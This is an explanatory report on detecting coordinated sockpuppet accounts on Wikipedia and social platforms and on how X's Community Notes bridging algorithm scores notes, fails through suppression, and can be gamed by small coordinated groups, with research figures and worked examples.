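Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) build this comparison into their method in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. They first measure how similar two accounts' activity is, giving rare items more weight than popular ones. They then simulate equally active accounts that pick items at random, with popular items more likely to be picked, and calculate how often chance would produce at least as much similarity. In data on a Cuban operation on Twitter, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance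 would produce at least that much similarity less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active one.

They tested the method on nine sets of Twitter accounts that the platform had attributed to information operations, along with control accounts that posted about related subjects. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control about three times out of four. Random guessing would score 0.5. The AUC ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the method did worse than guessing. It couldn't score about half the campaign accounts because they had left too little evidence.

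Silva and colleagues didn't test their method on Wikipedia, but it could be adapted by replacing hashtags with pages. That would have tested ADL's 30 editors more fairly than a raw count of tandem edits. The choice of controls matters as much as the method. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random sampling makes bot detectors look better than they are, and recommends testing them on innocent users who post as often as bots do.

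### Comparing writing styles

Authorship comparison means looking for habits of language that a person carries from one account to another. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, used the short comments that editors attach to their changes. They first trained a model on about 12,000 past investigations so that it could adapt to a new person from very little text. For each investigation in a separate set, they then trained the model on the sockpuppet group's most active account and tested whether it could distinguish comments by the group's other accounts from comments by innocent editors of the same pages.

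On 1,355 new investigations, the model found 71% of the sockpuppets' edits, and 69% of the edits it flagged were theirs. Two earlier studies reported better overall scores, but on easier versions of the task. The main problem was false alarms. Nearly a quarter of all the edits had no comment and many others had only a section name, which is normal on Wikipedia, so a sockpuppet who writes this way is hard to tell from thousands of other people.

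Raszewski and De Kock didn't test what happens when people use AI to rewrite their comments. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites evidence that models still struggle to imitate an ordinary person's style from a few examples. This is somewhat reassuring about impersonation, but sockpuppet operators only need to disguise their own style, not copy a particular person's.

### Evidence that only trusted volunteers can see

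CheckUsers are trusted volunteers who can see the internet addresses and browser details behind an account's edits. According to a 2021 version of Wikimedia's *CheckUser policy*, the system keeps this information for 90 days, so CheckUsers investigating a ten-year campaign can see at most three months of it.

CheckUsers are supposed to have a reason before they check an account. Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases* tells accusers to give evidence from the accounts' behaviour, and says administrators may block obvious, disruptive sockpuppets on behaviour alone. CheckUsers will not publicly connect an account to an IP address, and they will not check people who ask to be checked to prove their innocence. That last rule makes sense because the data can mislead. Students in one library may share an address, and a careful operator can use a different one for every account.

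It is hard to say how often these investigations go wrong, because outsiders can't see the private data. Raszewski and De Kock note that Wikipedia does not archive the cases of falsely accused accounts in one place, which makes it impractical to work out even the share of accusations that succeed.

The Wikimedia Foundation has been adding software to this process. Wikimedia's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* (2025) describes a tool that uses signals of abuse to flag suspicious accounts for CheckUsers, who then investigate them. In an earlier research project, Wikimedia had leaned towards a model that lists similar accounts for a CheckUser to consider, rather than one that labels accounts as sockpuppets, because labelling was likely to produce false positives.

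The Foundation has also hidden the internet addresses of people who edit without logging in, by giving them temporary accounts that don't show their addresses to the public. Sifaoui (2025) reports in *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* that, under a privacy policy updated in December 2025, those with access may use the addresses only to deal with abuse and other rule-breaking. Patrollers have complained that their work now takes longer, and Wikimedia's *Estimating TA's potential impact on patrolling times* examines whether temporary accounts are the cause. An outsider would also find it harder today to spot a group like the seven users who removed the link to Flight 17, because their shared range of addresses would no longer be public.

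### AI-run accounts that vary their style

Most detectors look for accounts that are too similar to be independent. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that one operator could run thousands of AI personas with lasting identities, each with its own tone and posting rhythm, and so avoid the similarities that older detectors rely on.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors of coordinated campaigns by adding fictional AI-written campaigns to real data from 195 channels on the messaging service Telegram. A detector for identical text found copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly, but its AUC (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel posted its own paraphrase. A detector for synchronised posting scored at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, but about 0.5 when they spread the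 posts over six hours. Both changes are easy for a campaign's operator to make.

Comparing meaning worked much better. It identified every campaign in which each channel posted four campaign messages a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian. It did poorly on campaigns of one message a day that avoided distinctive names. In those cases, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign, despite a high AUC of 0.87 to 0.94.

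To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest of these campaigns, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the honest ones. It wrongly flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. But during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, a detector based on wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Honest outlets that relay the same news agencies look coordinated, and which ones do can change with the detector and the week.

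An operator has less freedom on Wikipedia than on Telegram. AI-run accounts can vary their wording and when they post, but to change an article they still have to edit it or argue about it. Signals based on what accounts change should therefore stay useful longer than signals based on how they write. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) argues for examining an account's history, since cheap language models have removed the clumsy phrasing that used to give bots away. Operators can build up a history too, but that takes longer than changing how an account writes.

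### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 is coordinated, and that a detector catches 95% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 100,000 accounts, 100 are coordinated and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 innocent accounts. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are right, or 4.5%. In general, the share of correct alarms is

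*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of accounts that are coordinated, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of innocent accounts that it flags.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true share of coordinated accounts, but the detector's reliability depends heavily on it. If experienced editors have narrowed the search to a group in which 1 account in 10 is coordinated, 84% of the same detector's alarms are correct. On a platform for AI agents, *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 66% of accounts as puppets, and a manual check of 200 confirmed 94%. Such accuracy is much easier to reach where most accounts are puppets.

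By contrast, the model tested by Raszewski and De Kock wrongly flagged between 16% and 19% of innocent edits, judging by the published scores. Sockpuppets had made 34% of the edits in the study's data. If they made only 1 edit in 1,000, about 0.4% of the flagged edits would be by sockpuppets.

Combining signals helps much less if they produce the same false alarms. If a second detector were just as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, 69% of the accounts that both flagged would be coordinated. If it repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 8% would be. Some overlap is likely, because enthusiasts who edit the same pages will probably also edit them at the same times.

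A detector can also be set to flag only the clearest cases, though it will then miss most campaigns. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to link two halves of the same person's Reddit history. They calculate that even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match, the method would find at least 9% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. That calculation only works if the method made no false match among the 5,000 people tested who had no match. Even then, with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be high enough to make over 98% of the reported matches wrong. By the same reasoning, a Wikipedia detector would have to check about 28,000 innocent accounts without one false alarm before we could be confident that 90% of its alarms were right in the 1-in-1,000 example.

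### What a score can justify

A detector can save a lot of work even if 95% of the accounts it flags are not coordinated. If it takes 15 minutes to review an account, someone who picks accounts at random will spend about 250 hours for each coordinated one they find, while someone who uses the detector's list will spend five and a half. This is a good reason to use a detector's score to decide which pages a person should read first.

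A developer can also give a flagged page less weight until someone reads it. If the flag is wrong, the model loses a little good text. The developer should still check which subjects and viewpoints lose weight, because errors like those on Telegram could remove one side's honest writers from the data. Automated reviewers also need practice at leaving accurate edits alone. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) includes a test of this, in which a moderation tool flags an accurate, well-sourced edit about a cartel and the AI agent should decline to revert it.

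No one should use a score to name or punish editors. In the worked example, that would mean accusing 1,998 innocent people to catch 95 guilty ones. Raszewski and De Kock say their model can't replace human investigators, and suggest using it as extra evidence or to prompt an investigation. Even a correct match may not show wrongdoing. Some people keep a second account for political articles because editing them under their usual name would be dangerous, and Raszewski and De Kock took no steps to stop their model from exposing such people.

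The methods used to detect a campaign can also be used to find an individual editor. Ladsgroup (2022), in *Privacy on Wikipedia in the cyberpunk future*, describes building a tool that compares editors' language and giving it only to CheckUsers. But the text is public, and Ladsgroup warns that an oppressive government could download it and compare it with social media posts. A reader commented below the piece that the Indian site OpIndia had already exposed and harassed an editor over Wikipedia's article on the 2020 Delhi riots.

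Language models have made this kind of search cheap. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the names and links, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It got 226 right and 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. People who link to their own profiles are probably easier to identify than people who are hiding. The wrong answers are also a danger, because a government or a mob may act on them without checking.

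A developer who only wants to know how far to trust a page doesn't need to know who wrote it. After calculating the scores, the developer can keep one for each page and delete the usernames and the links between accounts. If the analysis turns up strong evidence of a campaign, the developer should send it privately to CheckUsers or the Arbitration Committee rather than publish a list of suspects.

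## How a bridging algorithm decides that opponents agree

Community Notes can limit a group's influence without determining whether its members are coordinating. The bridging algorithm discounts one-sided support whether the supporters are running a campaign or simply share an opinion, so X doesn't have to accuse anyone of manipulation.

### Why counting votes wasn't enough

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and at first it counted votes. According to Poynter (2021), a note needed only three ratings, half of them favourable, for Twitter to mark it as helpful. That February, Twitter raised the requirement to five ratings and 84% approval, which only 126 of nearly 2,700 notes met.

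A higher threshold helps little if one camp is much larger than the other. Suppose 100 people rate a note that everyone in camp A likes and everyone in camp B dislikes. If the camps are the same size, 50% approve and the note fails. If 90 of the raters belong to A, 90% approve and the note passes without any support from B. With the same raters, a note correcting a falsehood popular in A would have almost no chance, however accurate it was.

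The mix of raters also changes from post to post, because people mostly rate notes they come across while browsing. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, point out that people who follow the author of a post are more likely than others to rate notes on it. In a simple vote, a politician's followers could therefore protect them from correction. Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, designed the bridging algorithm that replaced the vote on 28 February 2022.

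### The model term by term

The algorithm turns each rating into a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then tries to predict the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

- *μ* is the overall average, which is the same for every rating.
- *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater's leniency. Some people call nearly everything helpful, and this term stops their generosity from counting in a note's favour.
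- *f*<sub>u</sub> is the rater position and *f*<sub>n</sub> the note position, both on the main line of disagreement. Their product is positive if rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness score, the part of its support that the other terms don't explain.

For a note at 0.8, for example, the product adds 0.4 to the predicted rating if the rater is at 0.5 and subtracts 0.4 if the rater is at −0.5.

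The algorithm infers where each rater and note sits between left and right from the ratings alone. It uses matrix factorisation, a statistical method that explains a large, mostly empty table of ratings with a few hidden numbers for each rater and each note. Which side gets negative numbers is arbitrary (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*). By 2026 the table covered about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X recalculated all the hidden numbers every hour, according to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

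The algorithm looks for the numbers that make the following total as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (*μ*² + Σ *i*<sub>u</sub>² + Σ *i*<sub>n</sub>²) + 0.03 × (Σ *f*<sub>u</sub>² + Σ *f*<sub>n</sub>²)

The first part measures how badly the predictions miss. The other two are penalties that keep the hidden numbers small unless the ratings support large ones. Because the penalty on helpfulness scores is five times the penalty on positions, the algorithm attributes as much support as it can to people's positions before attributing any to the note. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they preferred missing some good notes to displaying bad ones, which they thought would damage the community and Twitter's reputation.

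The 2022 version of the algorithm first set aside notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It fitted the model to the rest and gave each note a provisional result. It then dropped raters if fewer than about two thirds of their early ratings matched those results, and fitted the model again. These filters, and others for people whose own notes had scored badly, removed roughly half of the raters.

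The walk-through *Community Notes by X*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that this asks people to do two contradictory things, to rate honestly and to predict what others will say. The criticism is fair. Contributors can't copy a published result, because only earlier ratings count towards their record, but they can guess what the crowd will approve of. When they do, their ratings are less independent than Condorcet's theorem requires.

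To appear on a post, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5. Originally, a note was labelled "not helpful" if it scored below −0.08. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) describes a newer rule, under which the score must fall below −0.05 − 0.8 × |*f*<sub>n</sub>|, where *f*<sub>n</sub> is the note's position. A note at position 0.5 therefore gets the label only if it scores below −0.45. Notes with scores between the two thresholds have the status "needs more ratings". A note's status can change for two weeks after the note is written, and then it locks.

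These are the rules of the core model. X also runs other scoring models and separately checks for groups of accounts that rate together. When Laprevotte rebuilt the core model from public data, only 59% of the notes X had displayed met both conditions. The rebuilt version matches X's only moderately well, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer can't assume that every displayed note scored 0.40 in the core model.

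### A worked example

Take four raters at positions −0.5, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Two notes receive these ratings:

| Rater position | One-sided note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The model in effect draws a straight line through each note's ratings, plotted against the raters' positions. The slope of the line is the note's position. The line's height at the centre, where a neutral rater would be, is the note's helpfulness score plus the overall average and the raters' leniency.

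The best-fitting line for the one-sided note is steep, with a slope of about 1.1 and a height of 0.5 at the centre. The line for the bridging note is flat at a height of 1. If the overall average and leniency add up to 0.3 for every rater, subtracting them leaves the one-sided note with a score of 0.2, so it stays hidden, and the bridging note with a score of 0.7, so it appears. The one-sided note would also fail on its position. This calculation leaves out the penalty terms.

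Suppose the one-sided note attracts ten times as many supporters at the same two positions and keeps the same two opponents. Now 20 of the 22 raters, or 91%, call it helpful. That is enough to pass the old 84% rule, but the score only rises from 0.20 to 0.21, because the model already predicts that people at those positions will support the note.

The penalties matter most for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that in X's current set-up they work as if every note began with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If *k* people have rated a note, and their ratings average *r* after we subtract leniency and the effect of positions, then

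score = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97).

With four ratings, our bridging note would score 0.22 (0.7 × 4 / 12.97) and stay hidden. It would need 12 unanimous ratings to reach 0.40.

The penalties also deal with a case that the simple line gets wrong. If 20 people at 0.4 and 0.5 approve of a note and nobody from the other side rates it, a flat line at 1 fits perfectly and the note would pass. With both penalties scaled as Laprevotte describes for the first, and the raters' positions held fixed, the penalties favour explaining the approval partly by a slope, and the score falls to about 0.29. If the 20 approvals came equally from both sides, the note would score 0.48 and appear.

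### Few notes appear, and many appear late

By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes on X. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.9% of these had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% needed more ratings. The display rate has since risen a little. Laprevotte counted 91,670 displayed notes, or 10.7%, among the 857,256 that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. At Meta, 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes by September 2025, and 6% of these, or about 900 across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, had appeared (Çıtak, 2025).

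Many notes stay hidden for lack of raters rather than lack of support. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that met all the core model's conditions except the required score of 0.40. About a third had ratings good enough that they would eventually pass if more like them came in. Many of these notes will never get those ratings. Among the older ones, 44% received no further ratings that counted after their first day.

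A developer who trains a model on Community Notes verdicts should treat "needs more ratings" as missing data. Using it as a negative label would teach the model that an accurate note on an obscure post is bad.

Notes on X appeared an average of 26 hours after the post in one study and 65.7 hours in another, according to the Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion for Meta. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours. If that rate held steady, about 95% of reposts would have happened by hour 26. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that roughly 80% of engagement is over by the time a note appears. This lower figure is compatible with the 95% because a few very late notes pull up the average delay. In November 2025 X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in response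 to criticism of these delays, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board.

To get more out of the same ratings, Goyal and colleagues give more influence to raters whose past ratings track the estimated quality of notes. Their method matches the current model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. "Accuracy" here means closeness to the score a note would get with many more ratings, because there is no list of correct answers to compare with.

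Laprevotte suggests publishing a note once its support is stronger, on eight measures, than that of at least five notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. Laprevotte compared their quality using ratings from people who had been shown notes at random by X. About 86% of these ratings were favourable for the added notes, compared with 87% for notes that only X's system published and 91% for all notes X published. This is good evidence that X hides many notes people would find useful, although the new rule would also make it easier for a few accounts to get a note published.

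### Accuracy and effects

Laprevotte reports that medical professionals in one review judged 98% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. In other research, notes and professional fact-checks on the same claims agreed far more often than they disagreed. These results are impressive for volunteers, but contributors writing about vaccine safety can cite a large scientific literature. Notes about a battle that ended an hour ago would probably be less accurate.

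There is less evidence that bridging itself improved the notes. Bertani and colleagues asked independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the 2022 change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Bertani and colleagues say in their discussion that the change was associated with "higher note helpfulness", which is too strong for this result. They have better support for describing a trade-off, in which the new algorithm settled fewer notes but required broader agreement for those it settled.

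The study also found that contributors split less neatly into two hostile groups after the change, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Perhaps people began to judge notes on their merits once partisan votes stopped working. But the programme was also growing, and the study had no comparison group that kept the old rule.

Wojcik and colleagues showed some Twitter users misleading posts alone and others the same posts with notes. In a survey of 7,387 people in December 2021, notes chosen by bridging made readers 41% less likely to agree with a post's claim. Notes chosen by the 84% vote reduced agreement by 22%, no more than the average for all the notes tested. In a second survey, of 15,935 people in April 2022, notes chosen by bridging reduced agreement by 26%. The second result is more reliable because Twitter had used the first survey to choose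 among several algorithms, and the one that scores best in such a comparison usually does so partly by luck.

In the later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Bridging had narrowed the gap in the first survey, where it raised ratings by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats.

Notes also reduce sharing. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. Later studies of X found that notes cut reposts by 45% to 62%, according to Laprevotte. However, research on the programme's gradual roll-out found only a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation. Delay and low coverage could explain the difference. If a note appears after 80% of a post's reposts have happened and halves the rest, it prevents 10% of the total.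 Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one. Averaged over all posts with a proposed note, the reduction would be roughly 1.3%.

Goyal and colleagues report that people of both parties trust notes more than labels written by the platform. Laprevotte attributes the advantage over bare warning labels largely to the notes' explanations of what is wrong with a post. If so, bridging may account for only part of the advantage, and a fact-checker who wrote an equally clear explanation might earn much of the same trust.

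### Can notes replace professional fact-checkers?

Meta has replaced its American fact-checkers with notes. *Community Notes PAO*, Meta's reply to the Oversight Board, calls notes "not a replacement" for content moderation, meaning the rules under which Meta removes harmful posts. The reply doesn't claim that notes do a fact-checker's job.

Supporters of notes have several good arguments. Fact-checkers are few, and about half of Americans considered them biased in a 2019 survey. Notes can cover opinions and politicians' posts, which Meta's fact-checkers were not allowed to rate. Notes also don't reduce a post's reach, whereas Meta could demote posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether one worries more about censorship or misinformation.

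Speed is a weaker argument for Community Notes than the figures suggest. During the 2022 American midterm elections, professional fact-checks appeared a median of four days after a false story first surfaced, according to Laprevotte, and notes on X take 26 hours on average. But a note's delay is measured from an individual post, which may come days after the story began. The 26-hour average also leaves out posts that never get a note.

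Critics worry most about which subjects go uncorrected. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, fears that "the claims that matter most, especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted", as quoted in Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking*. The Oversight Board's opinion for Meta gives this some support. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue told the Board that roughly half of the notes it studied were on soft news such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport attack in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread falsehoods published 1,060 posts on X, only one of which received a note.

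Notes also depend on fact-checkers, who are among the sources that published notes cite most often. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore weaken its notes a year or two later. Many of the fact-checkers who wrote to the Board asked for notes and fact-checking to be combined, and one European network proposed a "fast lane" for notes by certified fact-checkers. This seems sensible, though automatic approval would remove the main appeal of notes to people who distrust fact-checkers. The Board didn't compare the two systems, because Meta hadn't asked it to.

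The evidence supports using notes alongside professional fact-checks, but not as the only check on divisive subjects, where the algorithm is least likely to display a note.

### Agreement across camps is not truth

The researchers Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn argue for bridging systems, which reward what people on both sides of a divide respond to well. Most ranking systems reward whatever attracts attention, and divisive material attracts a lot of it. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, had already used a similar idea. It groups participants by how they vote on each other's statements, then highlights the statements that every group supports. Community Notes places people along a line instead of sorting them into groups.

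A city that uses Polis to draft a housing policy is trying to measure what its residents can agree on. But when people check a factual claim, their agreement is only a clue to whether the claim is true.

Agreement between opposing camps can be a good clue that a note is accurate. Suppose half of the notes that suit camp A are accurate. A endorses 90% of the accurate ones and 60% of the false ones, while B, which would rather they were wrong, endorses 50% and 10%. If we know only that A endorses a note, the chance that it is accurate is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If both camps endorse it, and each judges independently, the chance is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.06), or 88%. However, only 45% of the accurate notes win endorsement from both camps, half as many as A endorses.

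All of that gain comes from the camps having different biases. If B shares A's misconception and endorses whatever A endorses, B's support adds nothing and the chance stays at 60%. The Oversight Board warned Meta about one form of this problem, in which rival groups share a prejudice against a minority and their agreement gets a false note published. The opposite error is probably more common in American politics. A note that states a well-established fact can stay hidden because too few people in the party that dislikes the fact support the note.

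Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, which depends on more than its accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues intended this because readers may dismiss a correct note if it is hostile or hard to read. For a developer, this means raters may have given a note a low score because of its tone.

Another weakness is that the model has only one line of disagreement. In the United States this may be a reasonable simplification. Goyal and colleagues note that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in Congress, and adding a second dimension to Wojcik and colleagues' model reduced its prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Elsewhere people may divide by religion, language, caste and party at once. The algorithm finds whichever line best explains the ratings. One expert told the Board that in a country with a clear left–right divide, this line might reflect how raters feel about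 a football star. Notes could then win support from both fans and critics of the player even if all those raters voted for the same party.

Outsiders can look for this problem on X because they can rerun the model on the public ratings and read the notes at each end of the line. They can't do this for Meta, TikTok or Google. Meta, which uses X's published algorithm, says it infers viewpoints only from past ratings, but it told the Board that it could not say exactly how many favourable ratings a note needs or how much its raters must have disagreed in the past. It gave the Board some overall figures in confidence and said it planned to release downloadable data similar to X's. As far as Selvam and colleagues know, TikTok and Google haven't disclosed their algorithms. A developer who uses notes from these three companies has to trust that the people who agreed were really opponents.

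## How bridging fails: suppressed notes and manufactured agreement

A bridging algorithm can fail by hiding a good note because too few raters on the opposing side endorse it, which researchers call suppression. Honest raters can cause this without meaning to. The algorithm can also fail by displaying a bad note because accounts under common control have posed as opponents who agree. This second failure, synthetic consensus, takes planning.

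### Good notes that stay hidden

Suppression is hard to measure on X because nobody has a list of the notes that deserve to appear. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by simulating both the notes and the raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and a position, gave each rater a leniency and a position, and generated ratings from these numbers with some randomness. They then ran X's published code on the ratings and compared its decisions with those it would have made using the true numbers.

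Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with the ratings spread across notes as unevenly as on X. Even when all raters were honest, they report that over 40% of helpful notes stayed hidden in every condition, although their discussion puts the share at 30% to 40% in the most favourable condition. The share rose above 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. In a smaller test, where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, only 1.3% of helpful notes stayed hidden, which suggests that missing ratings are the main problem.

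The algorithm's designers chose to accept much of this suppression. A note counts as helpful in the simulation if its true score is at least 0.40, but X's penalties hold scores down until enough ratings arrive. Under the formula in Laprevotte, a note whose score would eventually settle at 0.45 needs 72 ratings before it appears.

In return, the notes that do appear should be good, but in the simulation almost 80% of displayed notes were unhelpful when the notes themselves were sharply polarised. This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because few notes in that condition are good enough to display, so a small fraction of the bad ones can make up most of what readers see. In any condition, rarely more than 20% of the unhelpful notes were displayed.

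### How many accounts it takes to hide a note

Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked down notes they could see were helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, only unhelpful notes appeared. X's filter for raters who often disagree with the results caught most of these raters while they were few. Above 12%, they had shifted the results so far that the filter no longer counted them as wrong.

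In another test, the saboteurs marked down helpful notes from only one side of the political divide. Once they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all of those notes and left the other side's notes almost unaffected. In a polarised crowd, or one where people mostly rated notes from one side, saboteurs making up as few as 5% of raters could suppress nine in ten of the notes they targeted.

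A group could make up more than 5% of one note's raters without controlling 5% of all raters on X, which would take about 75,000 of 1.5 million people and seems out of reach for most campaigns. The simulation scattered its saboteurs across notes at random, but a real group can choose its targets. Displayed notes have a median of 57 ratings, so a dozen accounts that all rated one such note would make up about a sixth of its raters.

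Laprevotte tested small groups directly, by adding coordinated ratings to real notes in a rebuilt version of X's core model. The accounts in this table already had a rating history:

| Coordinated accounts | Displayed notes they could hide | Hidden notes they could get displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

New accounts were less effective than established ones at hiding notes, although five new accounts could still hide 48% of displayed notes. In larger groups, new accounts were better at getting hidden notes displayed. Ten new accounts succeeded with 32% of hidden notes, compared with 18% for ten established accounts.

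Hiding notes is easier partly because displayed notes tend to sit just above the threshold of 0.40, with a median score of 0.416 in Laprevotte's rebuilt model. The scoring also favours opponents. The overall average and a typical rater's leniency are each about 0.17, so the model's predicted rating is 0.34 before adjusting for the note or anyone's position. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, which is 0.66 above that baseline, and a "not helpful" rating counts as 0, which is 0.34 below it. To keep a score of 0.40, a note's ratings must average at least 0.40 above the baseline, so each "helpful" rating contributes a surplus of 0.26 and each "not helpful" rating a deficit of 0.74. If we ignore positions, one opponent cancels out nearly three supporters.

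For example, a note with 57 ratings and a score of 0.416 would fall to 0.394 after two "not helpful" ratings and to 0.383 after a third. In some cases X removes a displayed note only when its score drops below 0.39, and the third rating would then remove this one. X also has filters that Laprevotte's version leaves out, so these accounts would probably hide fewer notes on the real platform than the table suggests.

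### Attempts to hide notes on X

Five accounts worked together to remove notes from Conservative posts during the 2024 British general election, according to an analysis by Indicator. They targeted 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the party. They wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election. Indicator could not establish who was behind the group, and the Conservatives, Labour and X did not answer its questions before publication.

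The identical wording is good evidence that the accounts coordinated, but their effect is harder to measure. Corrective notes on the 84 posts lost their visible status more often than usual. However, a prime minister's posts during an election also attract many sincere supporters, who would vote against corrections without being asked. One way to isolate the group's effect is to rerun X's algorithm without the five accounts' ratings and count how many of the lost notes would have stayed visible. Indicator also found that some of the group's attempts failed and that its arguments were not always wrong.

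Other groups recruit raters in public. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine that gained "helpful" status within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, then asked its followers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found at least twenty other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

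Even if only one subscriber in 10,000 was a contributor and complied, the appeal would have produced 16 ratings, which could easily be enough. The raters would be real people with their own phones and rating histories, so a search for fake accounts would not find them.

Contributors can also block a note without any sign of a campaign. Indicator reported that a misleading post about the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi still had no visible correction after nine days because some raters argued that it didn't need one. Those raters may have been acting in good faith.

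### Notes that appear and then vanish

Notes often disappear after X has displayed them, even when nobody has organised against them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 13,202 (30.2%) later disappeared. The odds of disappearing were about 18% higher for notes on political posts and 17% higher for notes on health, but 31% lower for notes on science. Notes also disappeared more often when the post came from a verified account, an account with many followers, or a left-leaning rather than a right-leaning author.

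Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. When a note appeared, the rate of new ratings jumped by 39% on average, by 17% for notes that lasted and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, but while raters who usually agreed with the note's writer became more supportive, those who usually disagreed became more hostile. This second group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings this group gave after display, the notes' scores rose, most of all for those that had disappeared.

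Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of ideological or strategic voting than because of their quality. The rerun only weakly supports this, because leaving out the people who liked a note least will raise its score whatever their reasons were. A bridging algorithm also depends most on those people's opinions. If a note appeared because the first few raters from the other side happened to like it, later raters from that side who dislike it may be correcting a mistake.

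Some of the losses must also be due to chance, since a note can cross the threshold by luck and fall back as more ratings arrive. X now holds a note for 30 to 60 minutes after it first qualifies so that more ratings can come in, which should catch some of these cases.

Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordination. The 30% is therefore useful as a background rate for judging individual cases, not as an estimate of manipulation. The note about Jacqueline Kennedy might have disappeared even without the appeal on Telegram, although the timing makes the appeal a likely cause. A developer who uses notes as training labels should wait the two weeks until their status locks, because many of the notes displayed today will have disappeared by then.

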